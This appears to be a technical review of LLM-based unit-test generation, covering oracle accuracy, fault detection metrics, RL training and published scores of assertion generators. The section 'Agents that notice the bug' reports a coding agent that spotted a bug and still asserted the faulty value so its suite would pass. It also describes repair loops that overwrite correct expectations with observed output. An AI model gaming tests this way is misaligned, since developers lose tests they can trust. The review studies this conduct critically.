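Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured the two goals separately. Suppose a model writes a test with input *x* and expected output *y*, and the researchers have a reference solution *f*ᵣ and a faulty program *f*ᵦ. Over many such tests:

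- The attack rate is the share with *f*ᵣ(*x*) ≠ *f*ᵦ(*x*), so that the input triggers the fault.
- The output accuracy is the share with *y* = *f*ᵣ(*x*).
- The intersection is the share that meets both conditions, which makes the test fault-revealing.

The hardest of the researchers' three datasets has 170 short Python problems, each with a faulty program that passes between 50% and 95% of the benchmark's tests. In one prompt, they gave the model only the problem description and asked for any valid test. In another, they also included the faulty program and asked for a test that it would fail. They then trained the Qwen models with a method called UTGen and gave them the second prompt again.

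| Model | Method | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Failing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Any valid test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Failing test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | Any valid test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
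| GPT-4o | Failing test | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

Small models trade correct expected outputs for harder inputs, but larger models can partly avoid this. Asking the 7B model for failing tests raised its attack rate by 13.5 points but cut its output accuracy by 16.5 points, so it wrote hardly any more fault-revealing tests than before. The 32B model and GPT-4o doubled their attack rates without losing accuracy.

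Prasad and colleagues attribute the 7B model's loss of accuracy to harder inputs. However, the request for failing tests also put the faulty program in the prompt, which alone can mislead a model. The 7B model's accuracy fell even on inputs that did not trigger the fault, from 59% to 43% (calculated from the table). On another dataset, of 158 programs so badly broken that almost any input exposes them, asking for failing tests raised the attack rate only from 91% to 93%, but accuracy fell from 87% to 55%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of needlessly difficult inputs from the effect of seeing the faulty code.

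UTGen builds its training examples from ordinary programming problems with known solutions:

1. The model rewrites each correct solution into two faulty versions.
2. For each faulty version, it makes five attempts at an input that exposes the fault. The researchers keep the inputs on which the faulty version and the correct solution give different outputs.
3. They run the correct solution to get the expected output, so the examples contain no output that the model predicted.
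4. The model writes an explanation of why that output is right, and the explanation goes before the output in the training example.

This gave about 30,000 examples for each of the smaller models. Fine-tuning on them restored the 7B model's accuracy to 58% while keeping its attack rate above 40%. The tests were also more useful for repairing code. On the 170 hard problems, the 7B model fixed 29.4% of the programs with UTGen's tests, 24.1% with tests from the failing-test prompt, and 17.1% with tests from the description alone. The repair procedure takes a vote on each expected output. On a larger set of problems, removing the vote lowered the repair rate by 11.4 points with UTGen's tests but by only 4.0 points with tests from the description alone, as one would expect if UTGen's inputs are harder.

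On the badly broken programs, however, training for hard inputs made the tests less likely to reveal faults. Of the 7B model's ordinary tests, 86.5% were fault-revealing, compared with 72.5% of UTGen's.

### Potential and effective detection

Prasad's measures score one test against one faulty program. In a suite, one test's mistake may not matter if another test catches the same fault. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, therefore score whole suites against a collection of faulty programs. (The same team wrote the survey of test generation cited earlier.)

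For an input *x*, let *D*(*x*) be the set of faulty programs whose behaviour on *x* differs from the reference output. The suite's potential detection is the share of all the faulty programs that appear in *D*(*x*) for at least one of its inputs. This is what the suite would catch if every expected output were right. Its effective detection counts only the inputs whose expected outputs are in fact right. Oracle conversion is the ratio of the two, added up over all tasks:

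oracle conversion = Σ (programs effectively detected) / Σ (programs potentially detected)

Suppose a suite has two tests. The input of the first could catch faulty programs *a* and *b*, and the input of the second could catch *b* and *c*, but only the first has the right expected output. The suite potentially detects all three programs but effectively detects only *a* and *b*, so its oracle conversion is 2/3. The suite misses only *c* because of the wrong output, since the first test still catches *b*. Multiplying the three potential detections by the test accuracy of 50% would give 1.5, which is lower than the two effective detections.

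A test with a wrong expected output doesn't count as catching any faults here, even if the faulty programs fail it. Otherwise a test that expects 1,000 for every basket would appear to catch every fault.

Liang and colleagues used these measures to study what happens when a model learns to write tests by reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen3.5-9B programming-contest problems without examples or code, and asked for five complete tests in a single response. The model trained on 506 problems, and the researchers evaluated it on 142 others. Each problem had 5 to 8 reference programs, which had to agree on an output for the input to count as valid, and 5 to 19 faulty ones. The full reward for a correctly formatted response was:

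*r* = 0.05*F* + 0.05*Q* + 0.15*V* + 0.25*C* + 0.25*K* + 0.25*O* − 0.10*L*

*F* rewards the right format, and *Q* rewards the right number of distinct tests. *V* is the share of valid inputs, *C* is the share of correct tests, *K* is effective detection, and *O* is potential detection. *L* penalises very long responses. The *O* term gives credit for a revealing input even if the model got its output wrong. Without *O*, that test would earn no more than one with a useless input and an equally wrong output. To test the detection terms, the researchers also trained the model once without *O* and once without both *K* and *O*.

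| Training | Correct tests | Potential detection | Effective detection | Oracle conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 24.1% | 12.2% | 49.7% |
| No detection rewards, 50 steps | 47.0% | 21.6% | 14.4% | 65.9% |
| Effective detection only, 50 steps | 45.6% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 59.5% |
| Both detection rewards, 50 steps | 40.7% | 24.4% | 13.7% | 55.7% |
| Both detection rewards, 75 steps | 42.5% | 25.3% | 14.2% | 56.5% |

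(The rows for trained models are averages over three runs.)

Before training, the model's inputs could have exposed 24% of the faulty programs, but half of those went undetected because the expected outputs were wrong. Training with the full reward raised test accuracy by 14 points but effective detection by only 2, so many of the additional correct tests evidently exposed no additional faulty programs. Whole suites remained unreliable, since all five tests were correct on only 7.3% of the problems, up from 6.3% before training.

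Leaving out both detection rewards produced the most correct tests, but the inputs were less likely to reveal bugs. Potential detection fell below the untrained model's in all three runs, a drop that accuracy alone doesn't show. The model still had the highest effective detection in the table because a much larger share of its bug-revealing inputs came with correct expected outputs. However, the differences in effective detection are too small to rank the rewards. Individual runs ranged from 13.6% to 15.1% without the detection rewards and from 11.9% to 14.8% after 50 steps with both. The researchers also chose 75 steps after seeing a result on the evaluation problems, which may slightly inflate the results in the last row.

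Training with the full reward led the model to write inputs that triggered new faults, but it usually failed to predict the outputs needed to catch them. After 50 steps, its inputs triggered faults in 254 programs that inputs from the model trained without detection rewards had not, but its tests caught only 32% of these. It did worst on inputs that could expose more than half of a problem's faulty programs, giving the correct output for 3 of 27. The model trained without detection rewards was correct on 10 of its 25 such inputs, though these samples are too small to give precise rates.

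### Predicting outputs for the same inputs

Training with detection rewards might have lowered accuracy because the model chose harder inputs, or because it became worse at predicting outputs. To find out, Liang's team took the three models trained for 50 steps and had each write tests for 64 of the training problems. They kept the inputs, discarded the expected outputs, and asked all three models to predict the outputs for every set of inputs.

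| Inputs written by the model trained with | Outputs predicted by: no detection rewards | Outputs predicted by: effective only | Outputs predicted by: both rewards | Potential detection of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection rewards | 62.7% | 64.1% | 63.3% | 18.9% |
| Effective detection only | 59.6% | 59.2% | 59.9% | 20.9% |
| Both detection rewards | 56.2% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 20.7% |

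Each column shows the same model predicting outputs for different inputs. Every model did worse on the inputs in the second row than on those in the first, by 3.8 points on average. Each row shows different models predicting outputs for the same inputs. On inputs that both models completed, the model trained to detect faults predicted outputs 1.2 points more accurately than the one trained without detection rewards. So its tests were less accurate because it had chosen harder inputs, not because it had become worse at working out answers. Those harder inputs could also catch 2 points more of the faulty programs.

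The reward for potential detection made the inputs another 2.9 points harder to predict but no more revealing on these problems. The model that received it was also slightly worse at predicting outputs for identical inputs.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit when changing the reward in a system without an adversary. With separate rewards for correct outputs and fault-triggering inputs, the model's inputs triggered the fault 62.6% of the time, but its outputs were right only 44.7% of the time. Rewarding only tests that achieved both lowered the first figure to 47.5% and raised the second to 67.7%. The share of fault-revealing tests was about 30% either way.

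The full system, ATGen, also has an adversary, a second model that keeps supplying wrong programs that pass the tests written so far. On 911 faulty programs, the 7B version reached 74.4% output accuracy, compared with 31.8% for UTGen, and 37.0% of its tests were fault-revealing, compared with 16.2%. (The paper calls the second measure the "attack rate", but it corresponds to Prasad's intersection because it counts only correct tests.) Most of the improvement on this measure came from reinforcement learning without the adversary, which raised the 7B model's score from 14.4% to 34.0%. Adding the adversary raised it to 37.0%.

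A much stronger model may hardly face the trade-off. Liang's team also tested a service labelled GPT-5.6 Sol, although they reached it through a third party and could not confirm the model's identity. Its tests were correct 76.2% of the time, and its oracle conversion was 95.8%, so wrong expected outputs reduced its detection only slightly. Its main limit was its inputs, since the five it wrote per problem could expose only 40.2% of the faulty programs. Other recent models were closer to the small one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a potential detection of 32.9% and converted 52.1% of it, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a lower potential detection (25.2%) but converted a larger share of it (60.1%).

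### What to report

A high score on any one of these measures can be misleading. Test accuracy rises if the inputs get easier. Potential detection ignores the expected outputs. Oracle conversion can reach 100% for a suite that finds one obvious fault and misses all the others. Evaluations of test generators should therefore report test accuracy, potential detection and effective detection together, along with the number of tests per task. Effective detection matters most for catching bugs, and test accuracy and potential detection help explain why it is high or low.

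Potential detection can far exceed effective detection. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, test suites selected for high coverage triggered between 32% and 39% of subtle faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%. The models had seen the faulty code when they wrote the tests, so much of the loss probably came from copying its behaviour rather than from the difficulty of the inputs. Reports should state what information a generator had, and the survey by Liang and colleagues recommends recording this separately for training, test writing and evaluation. UTGen, for example, sees the faulty program during both training and test writing, but needs a reference solution only for training. The contest experiment gave its model only the problem statement, so its results are not directly comparable with UTGen's.

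Scores should be divided by a fixed number of tests, so that a model can't improve its score by leaving out the hard ones. Liang's team divided by five tests per problem even when a model returned fewer. In one run, after 75 steps, the model wrote such a long fifth input on nine problems that its response was cut off and none of its tests were usable, so all nine problems counted as zero.

If accuracy changes after someone switches models or rewrites a prompt, the fixed-input experiment is worth repeating on a small scale. The old and new versions each generate a set of inputs and predict the output for every input in both sets, and a reference solution supplies the correct outputs. If both versions do worse on the new inputs, the inputs have become harder. If the new version does worse than the old one on the old inputs, its predictions have become less accurate.

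### How many hard inputs to include

Oracle conversion is a good guide to whether to improve the inputs or the expected outputs first. If it is close to 100%, as it was for the service labelled GPT-5.6 Sol, harder and more varied inputs should catch more faults while adding few wrong expected outputs. If it is around 50%, many of the added hard inputs will have wrong expected outputs, so better output prediction is likely to help more.

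Suppose an easy input could catch 10% of the faulty programs, and the model predicts its output correctly 90% of the time. On average, it catches 9%. A hard input that could catch 40%, but whose output the model predicts correctly 20% of the time, catches 8%. The two are almost equally good at finding faults, but the hard input produces a wrong test 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the easy one. This rough calculation ignores overlap between tests, so it undervalues a hard input that catches faults no other test catches.

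The choice also depends on which faults are likely. Prasad's results suggest that ordinary inputs are enough for badly broken code, and that targeted inputs are worth using when the code already passes most tests, even though their expected outputs are less often correct.

How much inaccuracy is tolerable depends on how the results will be used. One common use is to generate several candidate programs and keep the one that passes the most tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, worked out when this is reliable. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ the share that are correct and catch a given wrong candidate, taking the candidate that is hardest to catch. If δ is greater than α, the tests are independent, and at least one of *N* candidates is correct, then the probability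 of choosing a wrong one after *K* tests is at most

(*N* − 1) × exp(−*K*(δ − α)²/2)

With 10 candidates, 300 tests, δ at 30% and α at 10%, the formula gives about 2%. If α rises to 20%, the result is above 100%, so there is no guarantee.

The condition is conservative because it treats every wrong expected output as if it favoured a wrong candidate, when in practice many match no candidate. The test that expects 46 for [12, 18, 21] fails every version of `total` and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas the one that expects 55 for [20, 30] gives the faulty version an extra point. Ranking can therefore still work with a fair number of miscalculated outputs on hard inputs. If a program must pass the whole suite, however, either test would reject the correct function, so a hard input is safe only if someone has checked its output independently.

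Xu and colleagues suggest training a test generator in two stages. They rewarded only correct outputs until about 75% of the model's tests were correct, and then rewarded only correct tests that exposed a particular wrong program. When they started with the second reward, the model received almost no reward for a long time, because its tests were rarely both correct and able to expose the wrong program. When a 7B model trained in two stages chose among 16 candidate programs, using its own tests and one supplied test per problem, 39.4% of its choices were correct, compared with 36.7% for a model trained only on correctness. With only one candidate program, both models were correct about 24% of the time.

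Often the best inputs are likely to expose faults and have outputs that are easy to work out. The prompt in Liang's experiment specified boundary values, ties and other special cases, as well as "small cases whose outputs can be derived reliably". For the delivery fee, [10] and [100] check the ordinary behaviour on each side of the threshold, [24, 25] checks a sum just below it, and [20, 30] checks the threshold itself. None of these needs more than two additions. A longer basket that also sums to 50 would increase the risk of a wrong total more than the chance of catching another fault.

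## What to do with a generated test that fails

When a generated test fails, the code, the assertion or the setup is wrong. A person would normally investigate which. Most test generators treat the code as correct, so they either change the test until it passes or discard it.

### The generate, run and repair loop

In the usual loop, a tool gives the model some code and asks for tests. The tool compiles and runs them, sends any error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version. It repeats this until the tests pass or it reaches a limit, often about five rounds.

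Such loops exist because so many generated tests don't work at first. Haratian, Akar and colleagues (2026), in *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation*, prompted GPT-4o once for each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) and reported a compilation error rate of 63%. Even with repair, many tests still fail. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, had three models write tests for 3,657 methods in six Java projects, with up to five rounds of repair:

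| Model | Did not compile | Compiled but failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7% | 30.9% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9% | 21.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 65.6% |

The researchers think wrong oracles caused most of the failures in the middle column, but they found it hard to distinguish these failures from ones caused by faulty setup, such as a badly simulated database.

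These models date from 2024, and current coding agents finish with hardly any failing tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote test suites for 240 open-source projects, and fewer than 0.2% of the finished tests failed. An agent can achieve this low failure rate by correcting its mistakes or by making its tests agree with whatever the code does.

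What happens to a failing test depends partly on what the tool sends back to the model. ChatTester, one of the earliest tools, returns the compiler's error message, which increased the number of tests that compiled by 34.3% and the number that passed by 18.7%. ChatUniTest repairs simple errors, such as a missing import or semicolon, without changing the expected value. TestPilot, a generator for JavaScript, and CoverUp, a generator for Python, also use the results of running the tests. CoverUp rejects any test that fails or adds no coverage, then asks the model for a better one in the same conversation (*CoverUp*, 2024).

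TestGen-LLM, which Meta built for its Kotlin code, discards any test that fails on its first run. It then runs the others five times to remove unreliable ones, and keeps the remaining tests that add coverage. Most candidates fail at least one of these checks, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026).

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, concludes that feedback from compilers and test runs helps make tests executable, but that its effect on the correctness of oracles varies.

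### Replacing 50 with 55

Suppose a model writes three tests for the faulty `total`, and all of them fail:

| Test | What happens | Change that makes it pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total(10) == 15` | Python raises an error because 10 is not a list | Write `total([10])` | A correct test that now runs |
| `total([12, 18, 21]) == 46` | The function returns 51 | Expect 51 | A wrong value becomes right |
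| `total([20, 30]) == 50` | The function returns 55 | Expect 55 | A right value becomes wrong |

The last two repairs both replace the expected value with the observed one. This is correct only if the code is right for that basket, which the test was supposed to check. In the last row, the original test revealed a fault, and the edited test passes only if that fault remains.

Discarding the test affects the suite in a similar way. Suppose a model writes ten tests for the faulty function. One correctly expects 50 for [20, 30]. The other nine use ordinary baskets, and two of those contain arithmetic mistakes.

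| Suite | Tests | Correct tests | Catches the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 10 | 8 (80%) | Yes |
| After replacing wrong and right values with observed ones | 10 | 9 (90%) | No |
| After discarding failing tests | 7 | 7 (100%) | No |

Test accuracy improves either way, because even the faulty function returns correct results for ordinary baskets, where the model sometimes makes mistakes. But a suite in which every test passes on a program cannot expose a fault in that program. Anyone who wants to judge a program should therefore not first change the tests to match its output.

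Discarding the failing test at least avoids recording a false value, but it leaves the threshold untested. Testing the threshold again would not help a tool that aims for coverage, because the tests with baskets [10] and [100] already run every line of `total`.

### Three tools on faulty student programs

*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) compared three tools that treat failing tests differently. GitHub Copilot wrote tests without running them. CoverAgent, an open-source tool inspired by TestGen-LLM, discarded failing tests, and CoverUp tried to repair them. Each tool wrote tests for 287 faulty programs that students had submitted for four assignments in an introductory Python course. Mathews and Nagappan ran the generated tests on the faulty programs and on reference solutions. They also recovered the tests that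 CoverAgent and CoverUp had rejected.

| Class | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 194 | 470, all rejected | 400, all rejected |
| Invalid | 66 | 1,296, all rejected | 235, all rejected |
| Weak | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Fault-enforcing | 12 | 171 | 62 |

Copilot's output revealed the bug for 68% of the programs and enforced it for 4%. Of the suites that the other tools kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's enforced the bug. But CoverUp produced suites for only 91 of the 287 programs, because its repairs failed for the rest. Over all 287 programs, CoverUp, which repairs failing tests, left a suite that enforced the bug for 22%, compared with 60% for CoverAgent, which only discards them. So only discarding failing tests can do at least as much harm as repairing them.

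The percentages evidently count whole suites, since the numbers of kept results add up to one per program. A single wrong assertion can make a suite fault-enforcing, so the share of individual tests that enforced a bug may have been much lower. Copilot may also have used a different model from the other two tools, which both ran on GPT-4o, so the comparison with Copilot doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The rejected candidates are stronger evidence, because CoverAgent and CoverUp had hundreds that would have revealed the bugs, and their own rules excluded every one.

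CoverAgent also asks the model to avoid tests similar to those that failed, which can steer it away from the faulty part of the code. Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on a version of SymPy, a Python mathematics library, that contained a real bug. For over three years, its Morse code table gave the digit 1 as four dashes, without the dot that should come first. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1, which left a gap in testing around the bug.

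### Agents that notice the bug

A model can also identify a bug and assert the wrong value anyway. Pasternak's team examined the records of 675 runs in which OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests for 225 projects. They found that the agent had kept a bad oracle in 75 runs (11.1%).

In one run, the agent noted that a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr², but its final test still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, instead of 4π. In another run, the agent first expected a `ValueError` when required inputs were missing, which matched a check in the source code. The program instead raised a `TypeError` when it tried to subtract one missing value from another, so the agent changed the test to require the `TypeError`.

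The instructions encouraged this. They prohibited changes to the source code and told the agent to stop when the whole suite passed, so it could not hand over a correct test that failed.

The 11.1% is a share of runs, and Codex wrote an average of 47 tests per project, so the share of bad tests was probably much smaller. However, the researchers could count only cases that left evidence in the records.

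Researchers tried a prompt that told an agent to derive expected results from an explicit contract, an invariant or an independent calculation, and never to change a value just to match the output. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. The new prompt also asked the agent to read all the source files and measure coverage, which could explain the improvement. The researchers did not report whether bad oracles became less common.

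### Faults planted in 145 pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment with faults planted in pull requests also shows how filtering affects individual tests. They used 145 merged pull requests (50 from SciPy, 50 from Qiskit and 45 from pandas) and chose the faults from 60,780 mutants of the functions the pull requests had changed and of closely related functions.

For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the diff between the two. A standard tool would have discarded any test that still failed after the six permitted turns, but the researchers kept these tests so they could classify them too.

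| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing, of tests that passed on the faulty code | 20.7% | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| Fault-revealing, of tests that failed on the faulty code | 14.0% | 10.9% | 11.4% |

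The last two rows, calculated from the paper's counts, show what a standard tool would have done with these tests. It would have discarded all 626 fault-revealing tests, and between 11% and 29% of the tests it accepted would have enforced the planted fault. At least one fault-enforcing test appeared in 92 of the 145 pull requests.

Many of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, like the SciPy test described earlier, and most of the rest asserted the faulty behaviour directly. Even without the tests that expected exceptions, there were 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. The enforced behaviour had existed before the pull request in only 0.2% of the cases the researchers could compare, so it rarely came from the old version of the code.

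At the end of each project's history, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults. These rates are high partly because Charoosaei's team planted the same fault again in every new version, and neither the fault nor the test changes unless somebody edits it. The projects' other tests often did not catch the faults either. A developer-written test later failed on the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, 8% of the pandas cases and 6% of the Qiskit cases.

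Planting up to 24 faults in one codebase at the same time made little difference. The other faults stopped a test from enforcing its own fault in at most 0.4% of the checks.

In the experiment, 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced bugs, but every program was faulty, so the share in an ordinary project should be lower. If one pull request in ten had a similar fault, it would be roughly 1% to 2%.

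The faults were also artificial. The researchers made them by swapping operators and changing constants or return values, a method that may overrepresent simple slips and underrepresent mistakes in an algorithm. They report that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. Their filter for equivalent mutants also removed some of the hardest faults, so tests would probably reveal real faults even less often. A stronger model than Haiku might detect more of the faults, but it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass.

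### When the current behaviour is the right answer

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) explains that TestGen-LLM discards failing tests because it cannot determine automatically whether a failing test has found a bug or has a wrong assertion. The tool keeps only tests that are suitable for regression testing.

This is what a developer wants for trusted code. If the shop's `total` is already correct, a test that expects 46 for [12, 18, 21] is a nuisance. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines a hardening test as one that protects code against future changes by catching at least one bug or type of bug.

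Regression oracles can also find bugs in new code if their expected values come from the old code. Suppose a programmer rewrites a correct `total` to make it faster and types `>` where the original had `>=`. A test generated from the original expects 50 for [20, 30], so it fails on the new version. The same failure would be a false alarm if the shop had decided to change the threshold.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such failures before a change enters Meta's codebase. In one version, a model infers the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways the programmer could have got it wrong. The system makes a mutant for each one, generates tests that distinguish the mutants from the old code, and runs those tests on the actual change. This produced at least one test that passed on the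 old code and failed on the new code for 7.9% of changes. A simpler version, which treated each change as if it were a bug, produced such a test for 4.0%.

Over about six weeks in 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about failures of this kind and asked whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took an engineer only a few minutes. The system examined only changes that Meta had flagged as high-risk, so a project that reviewed failures on all its changes might find fewer serious bugs.

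### A procedure for failing tests

The following procedure keeps the benefits of repair without letting the code determine what counts as correct:

1. **Repair compilation and setup errors freely.** Correct missing imports, wrong method names and badly constructed objects, but preserve the intended input and the expected result. Then check that the test still runs the real code. Konstantinou and Degiovanni's team found that models sometimes tried to fix an error by writing a new class to replace part of the program. Extra classes or interfaces, some of them harmless placeholders, appeared in 4% to 6% of generated files.

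2. **If an assertion fails, derive the expected value again from the specification.** Whoever does this should not see the implementation or its output. A model can do it in a fresh context that contains only the specification and the input. For [12, 18, 21], the prices sum to 51 and the fee doesn't apply, so there is a reason to change 46 to 51. For [20, 30], the sum is exactly 50 and the rule covers "50 or more", so the expected value stays at 50 and the test continues to fail.

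3. **Apply the same rule to exceptions and weaker assertions.** Changing `ValueError` to `TypeError`, or `== 50` to `> 0`, also changes what the test accepts. Each such edit needs a reason from the specification, and the tool should save that reason with the old and new assertions so that a reviewer can check it.

4. **Label tests of behaviour that the specification leaves open.** If nobody can settle the price of an empty basket, a test may record that `total([])` currently returns 5. The label should make clear that this is a regression oracle, so that a developer who later sees the test fail knows that the value came from the code. Such a test should not count when someone judges whether a program is correct.

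5. **Keep unresolved failures for review.** Store them separately from the passing suite, with the input, the expected and observed results, and the relevant sentence of the specification. A coding agent needs explicit permission to finish with such failures, since an instruction to stop only when everything passes encourages it to remove them. Until someone has reviewed a failure, it should count neither for nor against the program.

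Reviewing these failures takes time. In Charoosaei's experiment, a reviewer would have had to examine about seven to nine failing tests for each one that revealed a fault, even though every program had a fault. It makes sense to start with the tests whose second derivation gave the same expected value as the first, because a model is unlikely to make the same arithmetic mistake twice. But it may misread the same sentence in the specification twice, so the reviewer still has to check the specification before concluding that the code is wrong.

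## How to read the published scores of assertion generators

Some tools use a trained model only to write the oracle, an approach called neural test oracle generation. Another program, usually EvoSuite, writes the test prefix. The model receives the prefix with information about the method under test, and supplies an assertion or an expected exception. In the shop example, the model would receive `result = total([20, 30])` and should add `assert result == 50`. Published accuracy figures for these tools range from 18% to 96%, but neither figure measures how many bugs the assertions catch.

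### ATLAS, TOGA and TOGLL

Watson, Tufano and colleagues (2020), in *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases*, treated writing assertions as a translation task. They collected Java tests with a single assertion from over 9,000 GitHub projects, and assumed that each one tested the last method it called before the assertion. They replaced the assertion with a placeholder, appended the method's code and trained a recurrent neural network to write the missing line. Their system, ATLAS, reproduced the developer's assertion exactly 17.7% of the time. When they replaced most names and values with generic labels such as METHOD_0, the rate rose to 31.4%, or 49.7% when a match with any of five suggestions counted.

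Both rates leave out many difficult cases. ATLAS could use only 1,000 common tokens and whatever it could copy from the test prefix or the method, so the researchers removed tests whose assertions needed anything else, about 280,000 of some 750,000. A test that expects 35 for `total([10, 20])` would have stayed in the data only if 35 was one of the 1,000 tokens, because 35 appears in neither the prefix nor the method.

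Dinella, Ryan and colleagues (2021), in *TOGA*, had the model choose from a short list instead of writing freely. Their system works in three steps:

1. A classifier reads the test prefix, the method's signature and any documentation, and predicts whether the call should throw an exception. If so, the finished test expects one.
2. Otherwise, a fixed procedure lists assertions that suit the type of the result. For an equality assertion, the expected value comes either from the prefix or from the most common constants in the training data (eight of each type).
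3. A second model ranks the candidates, and TOGA adds the best one to the test. If the model is not confident enough in any of them, the test checks only that nothing crashes.

TOGA never reads the body of the method, so it can't copy a bug from it. But for the basket [20, 30], its candidate values would be 20, 30 and eight common numbers, so it could use 50 in the assertion only if 50 was one of those eight.

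On tests written by developers, TOGA chose the developer's exact assertion 96% of the time when its list of candidates contained it, and 69% of the time overall. A model that wrote assertions freely, without such a list, matched the developer's assertion 62% of the time. Together with EvoSuite, TOGA found 57 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J, including 30 that no other tool in the comparison found. In one of these, a faulty data structure still reported one item after a test had inserted an item and removed it, and TOGA correctly asserted that the count should be zero.

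Hossain and Dwyer (2024), in *TOGLL*, fine-tuned seven small language models on assertions that EvoSuite had written for 110 Java projects. On average, the models matched EvoSuite's assertion 55% of the time when given only the prefix, 64% with the documentation added, 75% with the method's signature added instead, and 77% with the method's full code. The final system, TOGLL, uses a model with 110 million parameters and takes the prefix, the documentation and the code as input. On 25 other projects, 25% of its assertions failed on code that the researchers assumed was correct, compared with 47% for TOGA. It detected 1,023 mutants that EvoSuite's assertions missed, compared with 105 for TOGA, but missed 3,690 that EvoSuite's assertions detected. On Defects4J, Hossain and Dwyer credit TOGLL with 64 bugs and TOGA with 31.

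### Exact match and mutation score

ATLAS's 17.7% and TOGA's 69% are exact-match scores, which count an assertion as correct only if its text is identical to the developer's. Researchers can calculate these scores without running any code, but the mutation score requires running the tests on mutants. To measure the oracle separately from the inputs, a researcher keeps the prefixes the same and changes only the assertions.

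Suppose the shop's function is correct and a researcher makes three mutants. The first has `>` instead of `>=`, the second subtracts the delivery fee instead of adding it, and the third returns 0 whenever delivery is free. A developer wrote the assertion `result == 50` for the basket [20, 30].

| Generated assertion | Exact match | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|
| `result == 50` | Yes | 2 of 3 |
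| `50 == result` | No | 2 of 3 |
| `result > 0` | No | 1 of 3 |
| `result == 55` | No | None, because the test fails on the original program and the researcher discards it |

Exact match treats the last three assertions as equally wrong. Softer measures of text similarity can do worse, since `result == 55` looks more like the developer's version than `50 == result` does. *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Neural Test Oracle Generation* (Shin, Hemmati and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example in which the developer used `assertNull` to check that a variable was empty and GPT-3.5 used `assertEquals` with `null`. The two checks are equivalent, but the generated one scored only 0.21 on BLEU, a text similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1.

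Shin and colleagues compared seven measures of text similarity with line coverage and mutation score for four generators, including ATLAS, TOGA and GPT-3.5, and found no significant correlation. On one project, GPT-3.5 scored highest of the four on every measure of text similarity but lowest on coverage and mutation score. A higher exact-match score alone is therefore not a reason to expect a generator's assertions to detect more faults.

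### Prefixes from the fixed program

The 57 bugs that TOGA found are a more direct measure, but the evaluation relied on information that a tester would not have. Dinella and colleagues ran EvoSuite on the fixed version of each program and kept only the tests that failed on the faulty version. A tester looking for an unknown bug has no fixed version and doesn't know which inputs expose it.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, measured how much this matters. They ran EvoSuite ten times per bug, on both the fixed and the faulty programs. They added a trivial baseline called NoException, which writes no assertions and reports a failure whenever a test prefix crashes.

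| Method | Source of the prefixes | Bugs found | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGA | Fixed program | 104.2 | 19.7% | 1.13% |
| TOGA | Faulty program | 64.4 | 22.1% | 0.38% |
| NoException | Faulty program | 44.4 | Not reported | 0.77% |

Using the fixed programs raised the number of bugs found by 62%. EvoSuite looks for inputs that reach every branch, so it can find the relevant input more easily if the fix added a branch for it.

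The false positive rate and the precision differ greatly because they have different denominators. In the terms used for the four classes of test:

- false positive rate = invalid / (invalid + weak)
- precision = fault-revealing / (fault-revealing + invalid)

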